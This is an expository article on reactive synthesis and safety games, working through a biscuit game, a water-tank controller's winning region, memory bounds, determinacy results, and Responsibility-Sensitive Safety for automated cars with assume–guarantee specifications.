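# Can a controller with full state information always enforce a safety property?

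## What it means to enforce a safety property

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. For example, two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track, or a program must never send a message after it has read a private file. Reactive synthesis is the branch of computer science that studies when a machine can guarantee such a requirement while its environment keeps acting, and how to construct that machine automatically when one exists. A first question is whether a controller that knows the full state of the system can always guarantee a safety property.

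A controller with full state information cannot always enforce a safety property. In a finite model, it can do so from exactly the states in its *winning region*, which a simple algorithm computes. This region may contain all, some or none of the states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Its extent depends on which moves the controller chooses and which it doesn't, and knowing the state does not change that.

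### A jar of biscuits

A household example illustrates most of the vocabulary. Ana and Ben share a jar of eight biscuits. They take turns, starting with Ana, and must take one or two biscuits each turn. Whoever takes the last one must go to the shop, and Ana does not want to go. The game comes from *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer, 2014), where it is played with balls and an urn.

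Ana is the *controller*, the party that chooses some of the moves and has to keep the bad thing from happening (control theorists say *supervisor*). Ben is the *environment*, which chooses the remaining moves. A guarantee has to hold whatever Ben does, so we treat him as an adversary even though he may not care who goes to the shop. The *state* is everything about the system that affects what can happen next, which here means the number of biscuits left and whose turn it is. The turn matters because a single remaining biscuit is bad for Ana on her turn and good for her on Ben's. Ana can see into the glass jar and pays attention, so she has *perfect information*, which means that whenever she moves she knows the current state and all the moves so far.

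A *strategy* is a rule that gives a player's next move for every history of play. One strategy for Ana is to take one biscuit at the start, then always take three minus the number Ben has just taken. Her first move leaves seven biscuits. Each of Ben's moves and her reply together remove three, so Ben faces seven biscuits, then four, then one, and has to take the last. This works however Ben plays, so it is a *winning strategy*.

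To follow that rule, Ana has to remember Ben's last move. She could instead look at the jar and take whatever leaves seven, four or one. This is a *positional strategy*, which depends only on the current state. Geeraerts and colleagues note that if the controller can win a finite safety game, it can win with a positional strategy.

Now suppose Ana faces seven biscuits on her turn. Ben can use her trick against her by answering each of her moves with three minus the number she took, which leaves her with the last biscuit. Her winning region therefore contains every count on her turn except seven, four and one.

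From every state in this game, one of the two players has a winning strategy. A game with this property is called *determined*, and many games besides the biscuit game have it. *Games on Graphs* (2024) includes a proof that a game on a finite graph is determined if one player tries to reach a set of states and the other tries to keep play out of it. Perfect information alone does not guarantee that a game is determined. Bojańczyk warns in a lecture on infinite games that, with the axiom of choice, one can construct games of infinite length in which neither player has a winning strategy, though safety games are not among them.

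Because the game is determined, if Ana has no winning strategy at seven biscuits, then Ben has one, and it beats anything she tries, even if she knows his rule in advance. *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, by Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, proves a general version of this result for two standards that a specification might have to meet. Under the strict standard, a single device has to meet the specification in every environment. Under the weak one, the designer knows in advance exactly how the environment will respond to everything, and has to produce only one correct run against it. The two standards are equivalent for a very broad class of specifications, which includes all safety properties. A controller outside its winning region would therefore gain nothing from learning the environment's whole plan, let alone from a better view of the current state.

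### Bad prefixes

"Something bad" needs a sharper definition before anyone can prove theorems about it. The standard one comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They model one run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the final state for ever if the run ends, and they define a *property* as a set of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states, and β for any infinite sequence of states that might follow. Then P is a safety property if and only if, for every run σ,

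σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i ≥ 0 such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

Every unacceptable run reaches a point after which no continuation can make it acceptable. The part of the run up to that point is commonly called a *bad prefix* (Tripakis, 2019, *Safety and Liveness*). In the biscuit game, a prefix is bad once Ana has taken the last biscuit. Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety properties, taken from concurrent programs, are that two processes never execute their critical sections at the same time and that a server never handles a later request before an earlier one.

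A *liveness* property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens, such as a program finishing or a request getting an answer. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The definition concerns whole histories, whereas Ana's problem was to stay out of certain states. A rule about histories can be restated as a rule about states if the state records enough of the past. For example, suppose a program must not send messages after reading a file. Whether a message is allowed depends only on whether the program has read a file, which a single yes-or-no entry in the state can record. With that entry, the rule becomes a ban on reaching certain states, and enforcing it becomes a *safety game*, a game played on a graph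 of states, which the controller wins if play never reaches a bad state.

Some safety properties need more memory than any finite model has. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a variable whose value at each step must equal the sum of all its earlier values. Checking this requires a running total that can grow without bound. Schneider thought such cases were rare among the policies that real systems enforce, which need only modest storage.

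### Halting and carrying on

Schneider's paper is mainly about a kind of computer security enforcement that he called *execution monitoring*. A monitor watches a running program, the *target*, step by step and terminates it when it is about to violate the policy. Firewalls and the access checks inside most operating systems work this way. Schneider showed that every policy execution monitoring can enforce is a safety property.

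The reason is that such a monitor's limits place three conditions on the policy. First, the monitor observes only one run, so the policy has to be a test that each run passes or fails by itself. A ban on information flowing from one variable to another is not such a test, since whether information flows depends partly on the values the variables would have taken in other runs. Second, the monitor cannot see the future. It cannot allow a forbidden beginning that later steps might correct, because the target might stop before taking them. Third, the monitor has to reject any bad run after finitely many steps. A policy that no user waits forever fails this condition because, however long a user has waited, the wait could still end. A policy that meets all three conditions has bad prefixes as defined above.

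Enforcement looks easy in this setting because the monitor can halt the target. If the target has not yet violated the property, halting it ensures that it never will. In game terms, every state that is not already bad is in the monitor's winning region, and the monitor needs no plan beyond recognising a violating step in time to stop it. Enforcement would be just as easy for Ana if the rules let her pass, since she could leave every biscuit in the jar and never go to the shop.

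Removing runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that stopped every program immediately would satisfy any such property but make the computer useless. Schneider mentions this limiting case as a warning about policies stricter than they need to be. He also notes that the method assumes that every relevant step reaches the monitor, that the target cannot tamper with the monitor, and that the monitor can stop the target.

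The assumption about stopping matters most here, because Schneider found a safety property for which it fails. The property is that no user may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. A bad prefix is easy to identify because it ends with a denial that has lasted too long. But halting the program doesn't prevent the violation, since time keeps passing and the user is still denied the resource. If the policy counts execution steps instead of seconds, halting works, because a halted program takes no steps. The monitor has the same knowledge in both versions. With a perfect view of the clock and the queue, it could still fail to enforce the limit in seconds because it can't stop time from passing.

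Schneider also considered a monitor that must always let the target continue by taking some other step in place of the forbidden one. He observed that this requirement would shrink the set of enforceable policies. Some acceptable histories have no acceptable continuation, and a monitor that may not halt the target would then have to allow a violation.

In synthesis, "enforce" always has this more demanding meaning. The environment alone controls some moves, which control theorists call uncontrollable events, and stopping has no special status. The rules may not allow it, as in Ana's case, or it may be unsafe, as when a ventilator stops with a patient attached. The controller must find a way to continue safely forever, whatever the environment does.

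The environment's moves can shrink a winning region, sometimes to nothing. By Abadi and colleagues' criterion, a specification made up only of safety properties is impossible for any device to meet exactly when it constrains the environment, that is, when the environment can make the bad thing happen. They describe this as a subtler danger than plain contradiction. In the biscuit jar game, suppose both players may now take none, one or two biscuits each turn, and the jar must never run empty. This requirement is not contradictory, because the jar never runs empty if both players always take none. But Ben can empty it from any state, so Ana's winning region is empty even though she sees every biscuit and may pass whenever she likes.

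### Church's problem

The demanding sense of "enforce" goes back to the logician Alonzo Church, who wanted a method for deriving circuits from logical requirements. He set out the problem for a 1957 summer institute in *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis* (1960), and returned to it in his lecture at the 1962 International Congress of Mathematicians, printed as *Logic, arithmetic, and automata* (1963). The circuit receives an endless stream of input bits and must output a bit for each one before reading the next. Given a requirement relating the two streams, the task is to construct a circuit that satisfies it for every possible input, or to show that no such circuit exists.

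This is hard because the device must answer bit by bit as it reads the input. Walukiewicz's *Synthesis with finite automata* illustrates the difficulty with the requirement that the input contain infinitely many 1s if and only if the output contains finitely many. A device that could read the entire input first would write only 0s if the input has infinitely many 1s, and only 1s otherwise. No device can meet the requirement online. While the input is all 0s, the device must eventually write a 1, since otherwise both streams would contain finitely many 1s. The input can then have a single 1, followed by 0s until the device writes another 1. Repeating this forever produces infinitely many 1s in both streams, which violates the requirement.

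A safety property can fail for the same reason as Walukiewicz's requirement, which is not a safety property, and it can fail faster. Suppose each output bit has to equal the *next* input bit. Every input stream has a correct output stream, but an environment that always sends the opposite of the last output defeats any device in one round. A list of the coming bits, fixed beforehand, would help the device, but knowing that the environment follows this rule would not. Perfect information in the technical sense covers the present state and the past, but not future inputs.

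Robert McNaughton proposed treating Church's problem as an infinite game between the circuit and its environment. Büchi and Landweber then solved it in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies* (1967; journal version 1969). They proved that in every game with a finite-state winning condition, one player has a winning strategy that a finite automaton can carry out, and that an algorithm can decide who wins and construct the strategy. The theorem covers liveness as well as safety, and in general the winner may need a finite memory of the past.

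A decision procedure that always gives the right answer may still take impossibly long. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* recounts that Larry Stockmeyer, in his 1974 thesis, called any search for an efficient algorithm "foredoomed", because translating Church's logical formulas into automata can produce automata whose size grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Safety games on an explicit graph are among the easier problems in the subject. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) gives an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of moves in the graph. The difficulty in practice is the graph's size. Geeraerts and colleagues point out that in typical applications, such as scheduling tasks on several processors, the graph is generated from a short description instead of being written out, and its size is at least exponential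 in the length of that description.

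## A water tank: computing where safety can be guaranteed

Ana wins the biscuit game by noticing a pattern of threes. Most systems have no such simple pattern, so engineers compute the winning region instead. The water tank in this section has made-up numbers and is small enough for readers to check the computation by hand.

The tank supplies a village. The pump runs dry at level 0 and the tank overflows at level 10, so the safety property is that the level always stays between 1 and 9. In each step the controller opens or closes the inlet valve, or leaves it as it is, and then the environment (the river and the villagers) determines the change in level. If the valve is open, the level stays the same or rises by 1 or 2. If it is closed, the level stays the same or falls by 1. The valve's motor is slow, so after a switch the valve must keep its new position for three steps, counting the step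 of the switch.

A state consists of the level, the valve's position, and the number of further steps (0, 1 or 2) for which the valve must hold that position. The valve is *free* when this number is 0. For example, if the valve is closed and free at level 3 and the controller opens it, the next state has level 3, 4 or 5, and the valve must stay open for two further steps. There are 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 states with a safe level. The controller always knows the current state.

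### Removing states in rounds

The algorithm starts with all 54 safe states. In each round it keeps a state only if the controller has an allowed valve setting after which every possible change in level leads to a state still in the set. It stops when a round removes nothing. In symbols, W₀ is the set of all safe states and

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wᵢ : there is an allowed setting c such that, for every change d possible under c, next(s, c, d) ∈ Wᵢ },

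where next(s, c, d) is the state that follows s after setting c and change d. "There is" comes before "for every" because the controller sets the valve before it learns the change.

The first round removes six states. In four of them, the valve is open at level 8 or 9 and must hold for one or two more steps, so the tank could overflow in the next step. In the other two, the valve is closed at level 1 and must hold, so the tank could run dry. All the states with a free valve survive, because the controller can close the valve at a high level and open it at a low one.

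The second round removes three more. Suppose the tank is at level 6 with an open valve that must hold for two further steps. A rise of 2 takes it to level 8 with one step still to hold, and the first round removed that state. The same happens from level 7. On the other side, level 2 with a closed valve and two steps to hold can lead to level 1 with one step to hold. The third round finds nothing to remove. These are the levels that survive:

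| Valve | Further steps to hold | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 1–9 | 1–7 | 1–5 |
| Open | 1 | 1–9 | 1–7 | 1–7 |
| Open | 0 | 1–9 | 1–9 | 1–9 |
| Closed | 2 | 1–9 | 2–9 | 3–9 |
| Closed | 1 | 1–9 | 2–9 | 2–9 |
| Closed | 0 | 1–9 | 1–9 | 1–9 |
| Number of states | | 54 | 48 | 45 |

The 45 remaining states are the winning region. In the other nine, the tank has not overflowed or run dry, but the controller can no longer guarantee that it won't.

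### What the controller may do

The winning region also determines which moves are safe. While the valve has to hold, the controller has no choice. When the valve is free, a setting is safe if every change it allows leads back into the 45 states. This gives the following rules:

| Level | Free valve, now open | Free valve, now closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep open | must open |
| 2–3 | keep open | either |
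| 4–7 | either | keep closed |
| 8–9 | must close | keep closed |

The thresholds follow from the three-step hold. Opening the valve commits the controller to three steps in which the level could rise by 6 in total, so it can safely open the valve only at level 3 or below. If it opened the valve at level 4, the level could rise to 6, 8 and then 10. Closing the valve commits it to a possible fall of 3, so it can safely close the valve only at level 4 or above.

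These rules describe the *maximally permissive controller*, the safe controller that forbids a move only if every safe controller must forbid it. In any finite safety game, as Geeraerts and colleagues note, every strategy that stays inside the winning region wins, so a controller may pick freely among the moves that keep the system there. A move that might lead outside is never safe, because the environment can take the system outside and then win. There is therefore one largest set of permitted moves, and every safe controller chooses from it while the system is in the winning region.

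Operators can use the remaining freedom to pursue other goals. One who wants to spare the motor can open the valve only at level 1 and close it only at 8 or 9. Another who wants a steady supply can open it at 3 and close it at 4. Both policies are safe, and neither needs a new proof. A shield separates safety from desirability in the same way. It is a component that blocks a learning system's unsafe actions and leaves the system free to choose among the others.

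Liveness properties don't generally have a maximally permissive controller. Suppose the village also requires the valve to open at least once, and the tank is at level 3 with a free, closed valve. The controller may wait another step, since it can still open the valve afterwards. But rules that always permit waiting also permit never opening the valve. Limiting the wait to ten steps is stricter than necessary, because eleven would also have been fine, and the same is true of any other limit.

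### Two smaller tanks

Now suppose the tank overflows at level 8, so the safe levels are 1 to 7. The same algorithm reduces the 42 states to 36, then to 33, and stops. The controller can still keep the tank safe from any state where the valve is free, but may now open the valve only at level 1, since three rises of 2 then take the level to 7, the highest safe level.

If we remove one more level, the safe levels are 1 to 6. The first two rounds remove nine of the 36 states, the same number as in the larger tanks. The third round removes the state with level 1 and a free, closed valve, because the controller must open the valve to keep the tank from running dry, but opening it might raise the level to 7. Later rounds then remove states that might lead to this one. The size of the set runs 36, 30, 27, 26, 24, 21, 18, 14, 6, 0, so the winning region is empty.

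There is also a direct argument. Suppose the environment always adds 2 when the valve is open and removes 1 when it is closed. The controller must eventually close the valve, or the tank will overflow, and must later reopen it, or the tank will run dry. The level is at least 1 when the valve reopens, and three rises of 2 bring it to at least 7.

The controller already has full information about this tank's state, so a better water gauge would not help. It lacks a suitable move, and a faster motor would solve that problem. If the valve had to hold for only two steps instead of three, counting the step of the switch, the controller could keep the six-level tank safe starting from 21 of its 24 states, including all those with a free valve.

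The six-level tank also shows why engineers cannot check safety properties one at a time. From any state with a free valve, the controller can prevent the tank from ever overflowing by keeping the valve closed forever, or from ever running dry by keeping the valve open forever. However, no controller can enforce both properties.

### Why the algorithm is right

The algorithm's answer depends on a theorem called *positional determinacy*. The states of a safety game on a finite graph divide into two sets. The controller has a single positional strategy that keeps the system safe forever wherever play starts in the first set, and the environment has a single positional strategy that makes something bad happen wherever play starts in the second.

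Let W be the set at which the algorithm stops. Every state in W survived the last round, so in each one the controller has an allowed setting after which every change leads back into W. If the controller fixes one such setting for each state and always uses it, a system that starts in W stays there and never reaches a bad state, because W contains none. This proves the controller's half of the theorem, with a controller whose choice depends only on the current state.

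For the environment's half, we give each state outside W a *rank*, which is 0 for a bad state and otherwise the number of the round that removed the state. A state with rank i of at least 1 failed the test in round i, so for every setting the controller might choose, some change leads to a state that was already outside the set before that round and therefore has a lower rank. If the environment always picks such a change, the rank, a whole number, falls with every step, so the system reaches a bad state after at most i steps. The environment needs to know only the current state and the setting just chosen.

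In the nine-level tank, for example, level 6 has rank 2 when the valve is open and must stay open for two more steps. The environment adds 2 to reach level 8, which has rank 1 with one such step left, and then adds 2 again. In the six-level tank the highest rank is 9, so the environment can force a violation within nine steps from any state. The simple plan of always adding 2 or removing 1 also forces a violation, but it can take longer. From level 2 with an open valve, a controller can survive it for ten steps.

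The set W is the *greatest fixed point* of the round. It is a fixed point because another round leaves it unchanged, and the greatest because it contains every set with that property. Suppose U is any set of safe states in which the controller can always remain. U is contained in W₀. If U is contained in the set at the start of a round, it remains in it afterwards, because the settings that keep the system in U also keep it in the larger set. The algorithm therefore never removes a state from U. The result is complete because the algorithm starts with too many states and shrinks the set. An engineer who instead built up a safe set from a few familiar operating states might stop too early and reject safe behaviour.

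The computation can also run in the other direction. It starts with the bad states and repeatedly adds the states from which the environment can force the system into the set. The result is called the *attractor* of the bad states, and the winning region is everything outside it. This is the same calculation from the environment's side, since the environment wins by reaching the states the controller must avoid. *Games on Graphs* uses this duality to carry each result about one kind of game, reachability or safety, over to the other.

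### How long it takes

A simple program that re-examines every state in every round can be slow on a large graph, because a round may remove only one state. A better program works backwards from each removed state. For every state, it keeps a count of the controller's settings that are still safe. When it removes a state, it finds the settings in other states that might lead there, marks them unsafe and lowers those states' counts. When a state's count reaches zero, the program removes that state too.

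This program handles each move once, so its running time is proportional to the number of states plus the number of moves, written O(|V| + |E|). It also finds positional strategies for both players. The nine-level tank has 54 states with 72 valve settings in all, and these allow 180 changes in level. A computer processes these moves in far less than a second.

The graph grows quickly when a system has several parts. Two such tanks that share a river have 54² = 2,916 joint states, and ten have about 2 × 10¹⁷. The running time is still linear in the size of the graph, but no computer can store the graph for ten tanks.

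Even once found, a positional strategy can be hard to store, because a plain table needs an entry for every state. Geeraerts and colleagues studied tables that leave out states where the controller's choice does not matter, either because play never reaches them or because every choice is safe. They proved that deciding whether such a table exists within a given size is NP-complete, even when the whole graph is available. No fast algorithm can therefore find the smallest table unless P = NP.

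Geeraerts and colleagues get around this difficulty by exploiting similarities between states. Sometimes one state is at least as hard for the controller as another, meaning that whatever works in the harder state has a counterpart in the easier one. The controller then needs an entry only for the harder state. In the biscuit game, Ana should take two from a jar of six and two from a jar of three, so one entry covers both. In general, the controller only needs to store the strategy for the hardest winning states that play can reach. These states form an *antichain*, a set in which no two states are comparable. Geeraerts and colleagues also built the comparison into an algorithm that explores the graph as it goes, which often lets the algorithm skip parts of the graph. They showed that the method applies to synthesis from temporal logic, to scheduling on several processors and to a problem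 about timed automata.

### Properties that depend on the past

A positional strategy for the tank uses only the current state, but that state includes some history. The number of steps for which the valve must still hold its position shows how recently it switched. Without that number, "level 8 with an open valve" would describe both situations where the controller may close the valve and situations where it may not.

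Adding a yes-or-no entry to the state to record whether a program has read a file is one case of a method that works for any safety property a finite monitor can check. Each state of a new, larger graph pairs a state of the system with a state of the monitor, and the pair is bad if the monitor has detected a violation. This gives an ordinary safety game, so the controller has a positional strategy wherever it can win. On the original graph, that strategy uses the monitor's state as memory.

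*Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn, 2024) determines exactly how much memory a controller needs. It distinguishes a set of forbidden moves on a particular graph, for which a positional strategy is enough, from a set of forbidden histories that applies to any graph. In one of its examples, moves are labelled *a*, *b* or *c*, and *a* and *b* must not both occur. The environment first chooses *a* or *b*, and both choices lead to the same position, where the controller must also choose *a* or *b*. The controller wins by copying the environment, but it needs two memory states to remember which move the environment chose.

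The general answer depends on what each history still allows. Let W now stand for the set of acceptable runs. After a history w, the acceptable continuations are

w⁻¹W = { ρ : wρ ∈ W },

which is called a *left quotient* of W. Two histories with the same left quotient are interchangeable as far as the rule is concerned. A controller that remembers the current left quotient therefore has enough information, and it can ignore the empty one because the game is then already lost.

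The controller can often remember less. If one left quotient contains another, a strategy that works under the smaller set also works under the larger one, since the smaller set is the stricter requirement. The controller can therefore sometimes act as though the stricter requirement applied, without remembering which one does. Colcombet and colleagues proved that the number of memory states needed is the size of the largest antichain of left quotients, meaning the largest collection in which none contains another. The example has three non-empty left quotients: one for histories with neither *a* nor *b*, one for histories with an *a*, and one for histories with a *b*. The first contains the other two, which are incomparable, so the controller needs two memory states.

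The proof that fewer states are not enough uses a small game. Suppose K left quotients are pairwise incomparable, and pick a history for each. The environment plays one of these histories, all of which end at the same position, and the controller must then name the one that was played. If it names the wrong one, the environment picks a continuation that is acceptable after the named history but not after the actual one. A controller with fewer than K memory states must be in the same state after two of the histories, so it names the wrong history for at least one of them and loses.

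To apply the theorem to the tank, suppose the positions of the game graph leave out the water level, and the rule bans any history of changes that takes the level outside 1 to 9. Each level has its own left quotient, and no two are comparable, because a higher level leaves more room for the water to fall and a lower one leaves more room for it to rise. Some games with this rule therefore require nine memory states, so the controller has to keep track of the level. If the only danger were running dry, a higher level would always be at least as good as a lower one. The left quotients would then form a chain, and one memory state would be enough, even with no upper limit on the level. The controller could play at each position as though the level were the lowest from which it could still win. Colcombet and colleagues derive this result, which others had proved earlier by different means, for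 games in which a resource must never run out.

Other rules require much more memory. Suppose the rule is that at least one of k colours must never appear. The largest antichain then has as many members as there are ways to choose half of the colours (rounding down if k is odd). With three colours the controller may need three memory states, and with ten it may need 252.

The theorem applies if every position has finitely many moves or if there is no infinite sequence of ever smaller left quotients, which is always the case when a finite monitor can check the rule. If neither condition holds, the theorem can fail. In one of the paper's games, the environment picks a number and the controller must answer with a number at least as large. The largest antichain has three members, but a controller with finite memory can give only finitely many answers, so the environment can pick a number larger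 than all of them.

### Determinacy beyond safety games

Safety games were among the first infinite games that mathematicians proved to be determined. In 1953 David Gale and Frank Stewart proved determinacy for every game of perfect information in which one player wins, if at all, after finitely many moves. In a safety game the environment is such a player. If the environment has no winning strategy on the controller's turn, the controller has a move that leaves it without one, since otherwise the environment would already have a winning strategy. If the environment has none on its own turn, no move it makes can give it one. A controller that always picks such moves therefore never completes a bad prefix. This argument also covers infinite graphs, but it does not show how to find the moves. In 1975 Donald Martin extended determinacy to all *Borel* conditions, which are built from the conditions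 in Gale and Stewart's theorem by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. They include practically every condition that computer scientists use, but not those of the undetermined games that the axiom of choice yields. Harvey Friedman had shown in 1971 that any proof of Martin's theorem would have to use the axiom of replacement repeatedly, a stronger assumption than mathematicians usually need for such concrete objects.

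Positional strategies also suffice for *parity games*, a much larger class. Each state of a parity game has a whole number called its priority, and the controller wins if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. A safety game becomes a parity game if bad states have priority 1, all others have priority 0, and play stays for ever in any bad state it reaches. Emerson and Jutla, and independently Mostowski, proved in 1991 that one of the players always has a positional winning strategy. *Positional Determinacy of Games with Infinitely Many Priorities* (Grädel and Walukiewicz, 2006) explains that the winner may need finite memory in *Muller games*, where the outcome depends on the whole set of priorities that recur for ever. Parity games also seem harder to solve than safety games. Cristian Calude and colleagues, in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, gave an algorithm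 whose running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial. Whether a polynomial algorithm exists has been a well-known question since at least 1991. A preprint, *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025), claims to have found one, but this still needs independent confirmation. The answer doesn't affect safety games, which have long had a linear-time algorithm.

A positional strategy takes few resources to run, so one might require players to use one. *Positional-Player Games* (Kupferman and Shenwald, 2025) studies the effect of this restriction. It changes nothing in an ordinary safety game, because whoever can win can already win positionally, but in other games it can leave both players without a winning strategy. In one example, each player repeatedly chooses up or down, and the first player wins if the two choices differ infinitely often. If both must use positional strategies, each has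 to make the same choice every time. The first player then has no winning strategy because the second might make the same choice, and the second has none because the first might make the opposite one. If only one player is restricted, the other can learn that player's fixed choice and exploit it. When early moves don't affect who wins, this kind of learning ensures that one of the players has a winning strategy, but in a safety game a mistake made while learning can be irreversible. The paper proves that, even with only one player restricted, there are games in which neither player has a winning strategy, including some where the rule is that at least one of several sets of states must never be visited. This is essentially the rule about colours for which Colcombet and colleagues calculated the memory needed. It is a safety property, and if the game state includes the monitor's state, positional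 strategies are enough to enforce it wherever it can be enforced.

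## A car boxed in by traffic: safety that depends on other drivers

The controller of the nine-level water tank can keep it safe because the model limits what the river and the villagers can do. The level never rises by more than 2 in a step, and if a flood could add 9, no use of the valve would be enough. Whoever builds the model has to choose these limits, which is easy for a pipe of known width but much harder for a car, whose environment consists of other drivers.

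*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that no automated car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision. Its example is a car in the middle lane of a busy road, with other vehicles close on every side.

We can model this example as a safety game in which the state consists of the position and velocity of every vehicle. The controller chooses the automated car's steering, acceleration and braking, and the environment chooses those of all the other vehicles. A state is bad if the automated car is touching another vehicle. We can give the controller perfect information, so that it knows the exact state.

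Now the driver on the left steers right. If the automated car holds its course, the two collide. If it moves right, it hits the car there. The car ahead can brake and the car behind can close up, so the automated car cannot escape by speeding up or slowing down. The environment therefore has a winning strategy, so the controller cannot guarantee safety.

The car can't reliably avoid this state, because the other drivers can produce it. In the terms used for the tank, the attractor of the collision states includes so much of ordinary traffic that the winning region contains almost no state in which the car is on a public road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot. The motion-planning paper *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts the argument.

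A designer who finds the winning region empty or nearly empty can add a means of control, such as the faster motor in the six-level tank. But no steering or braking system would free the boxed-in car. The other option is to assume that the environment won't make certain moves.

### Not causing a collision

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took the second option. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), requires only that the automated car never *cause* a collision. It formalises the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Human drivers prepare for the worst that others might reasonably do, rather than everything they could physically do, and RSS defines what counts as reasonable in numerical terms.

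The model starts from five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way when others don't yield, and it must take care where its view is limited. It must also avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

The rules have to both prevent harm and permit normal driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust their speed. That is one way to interpret being careful, but in most countries such a car would block traffic.

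### How far behind to stay

The first rule gives a formula for the minimum following distance. Suppose two cars drive in the same direction in a single lane and never reverse. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows while the rear car is accelerating and takes time to react.

Write v for the rear car's speed and u for the front car's. Let ρ be the rear car's reaction time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, b the least braking it commits to afterwards, and B the most the front car will brake. B is larger than b. The rear car's movement has two parts:

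- While reacting, it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
- While braking to a stop, it covers (v + aρ)² / 2b.

The front car covers u² / 2B before it stops. The gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, because once the two speeds are equal the front car is always the slower one, and the gap only shrinks. The rear car therefore needs a starting gap of at least

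d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the reaction time is 1 s, and a, b and B are 3, 4 and 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 m while it reacts and reaches 23 m/s. It then needs 23² / 8 = 66.125 m to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m. The minimum distance is 21.5 + 66.125 − 25 = 62.625 m, or about three seconds' travel at 20 m/s.

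The answer depends heavily on the parameters. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest:

| Change | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 62.6 m |
| Reaction time 0.5 s | 43.2 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 40.6 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 67.6 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 87.6 m |

When the distance becomes unsafe, RSS prescribes a *proper response*. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during its reaction time, and must then brake by at least b until it has stopped or the distance is safe again. Once stopped, it may not set off while the distance is unsafe. The proof is by induction over dangerous episodes. Each episode begins when the gap has just fallen to the minimum distance, which leaves enough room for the proper response. It ends with the rear car stopped or at a safe distance, so the next episode begins under the same conditions.

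The safe distances serve the same purpose as the tank's winning region, in a game where the front car has fewer moves. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof that the model is safe and optimal along the direction of the lane. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete choices.

With the six-level tank, a controller could prevent overflowing or running dry, but not both. RSS avoids this kind of conflict by design. In the single-lane model, every duty a car has towards another is an upper limit on its acceleration, so it can work out the limit for each nearby car separately and obey the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

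### If the environment keeps A, the system keeps G

RSS is a case of *synthesis under assumptions*. The designer writes down an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G for the system, and looks for a controller that satisfies

A → G

on every run. For the following car, A is that the car in front never reverses or brakes harder than 8 m/s², and G is that the following car never hits it. Specifications of this form are called *assume–guarantee* specifications.

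The formula A → G has a well-known defect: a controller can satisfy it by making A false, because an implication is true whenever its first part is false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of his players gets injured, and who can then keep his promise by injuring a player himself.

The same thing can happen in the biscuit game where Ana and Ben may each take none, one or two biscuits and the jar must never run empty. Ana has no winning strategy, so we might assume that the jar holds at least three biscuits whenever Ben's turn comes, which would prevent him from emptying it. But Ana can take biscuits until fewer than three are left on Ben's turn, and then empty the jar herself. Every such run satisfies A → G because the assumption A is false.

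Bloem and colleagues' paper gives the example of a server that must grant every request in the next step, assuming that the client makes infinitely many requests but never repeats one before it has been granted. A server that grants nothing satisfies this specification, because after the first request the client must either repeat it too early or stop making requests, and both break the assumption.

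A widely used method called GR(1) synthesis partly fixes this. It requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. The idle server now fails, because it misses a deadline before the client has done anything wrong. But if the server only has to grant each request *eventually*, it never misses a deadline, so its trick works again. Ana's trick also still works, because she breaks the assumption before she empties the jar.

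Suppose a car may assume that the driver behind keeps a safe distance. The car could make this assumption false by cutting in just ahead of someone, which the second RSS rule forbids. The assumption that the car in front brakes no harder than a set limit is more robust, because the driver in front can respect that limit whatever the car behind does.

### What to ask of a controller and of an assumption

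Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a system that relies on assumptions:

- *Be Correct*: fulfil the guarantees if the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- *Don't be Lazy*: fulfil them as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- *Never Give Up*: if no strategy works against every environment, try to succeed against the one that is actually there.
- *Cooperate*: where possible, help the environment to fulfil the assumptions.

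Ordinary synthesis from A → G meets only the first goal. An air traffic system built for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals could stop serving all planes if 100 arrived at once, and still count as correct. Some methods do better on the second goal. A *k-resilient* controller, for example, tolerates up to k violations of the assumptions if it then has enough time to recover before the next ones.

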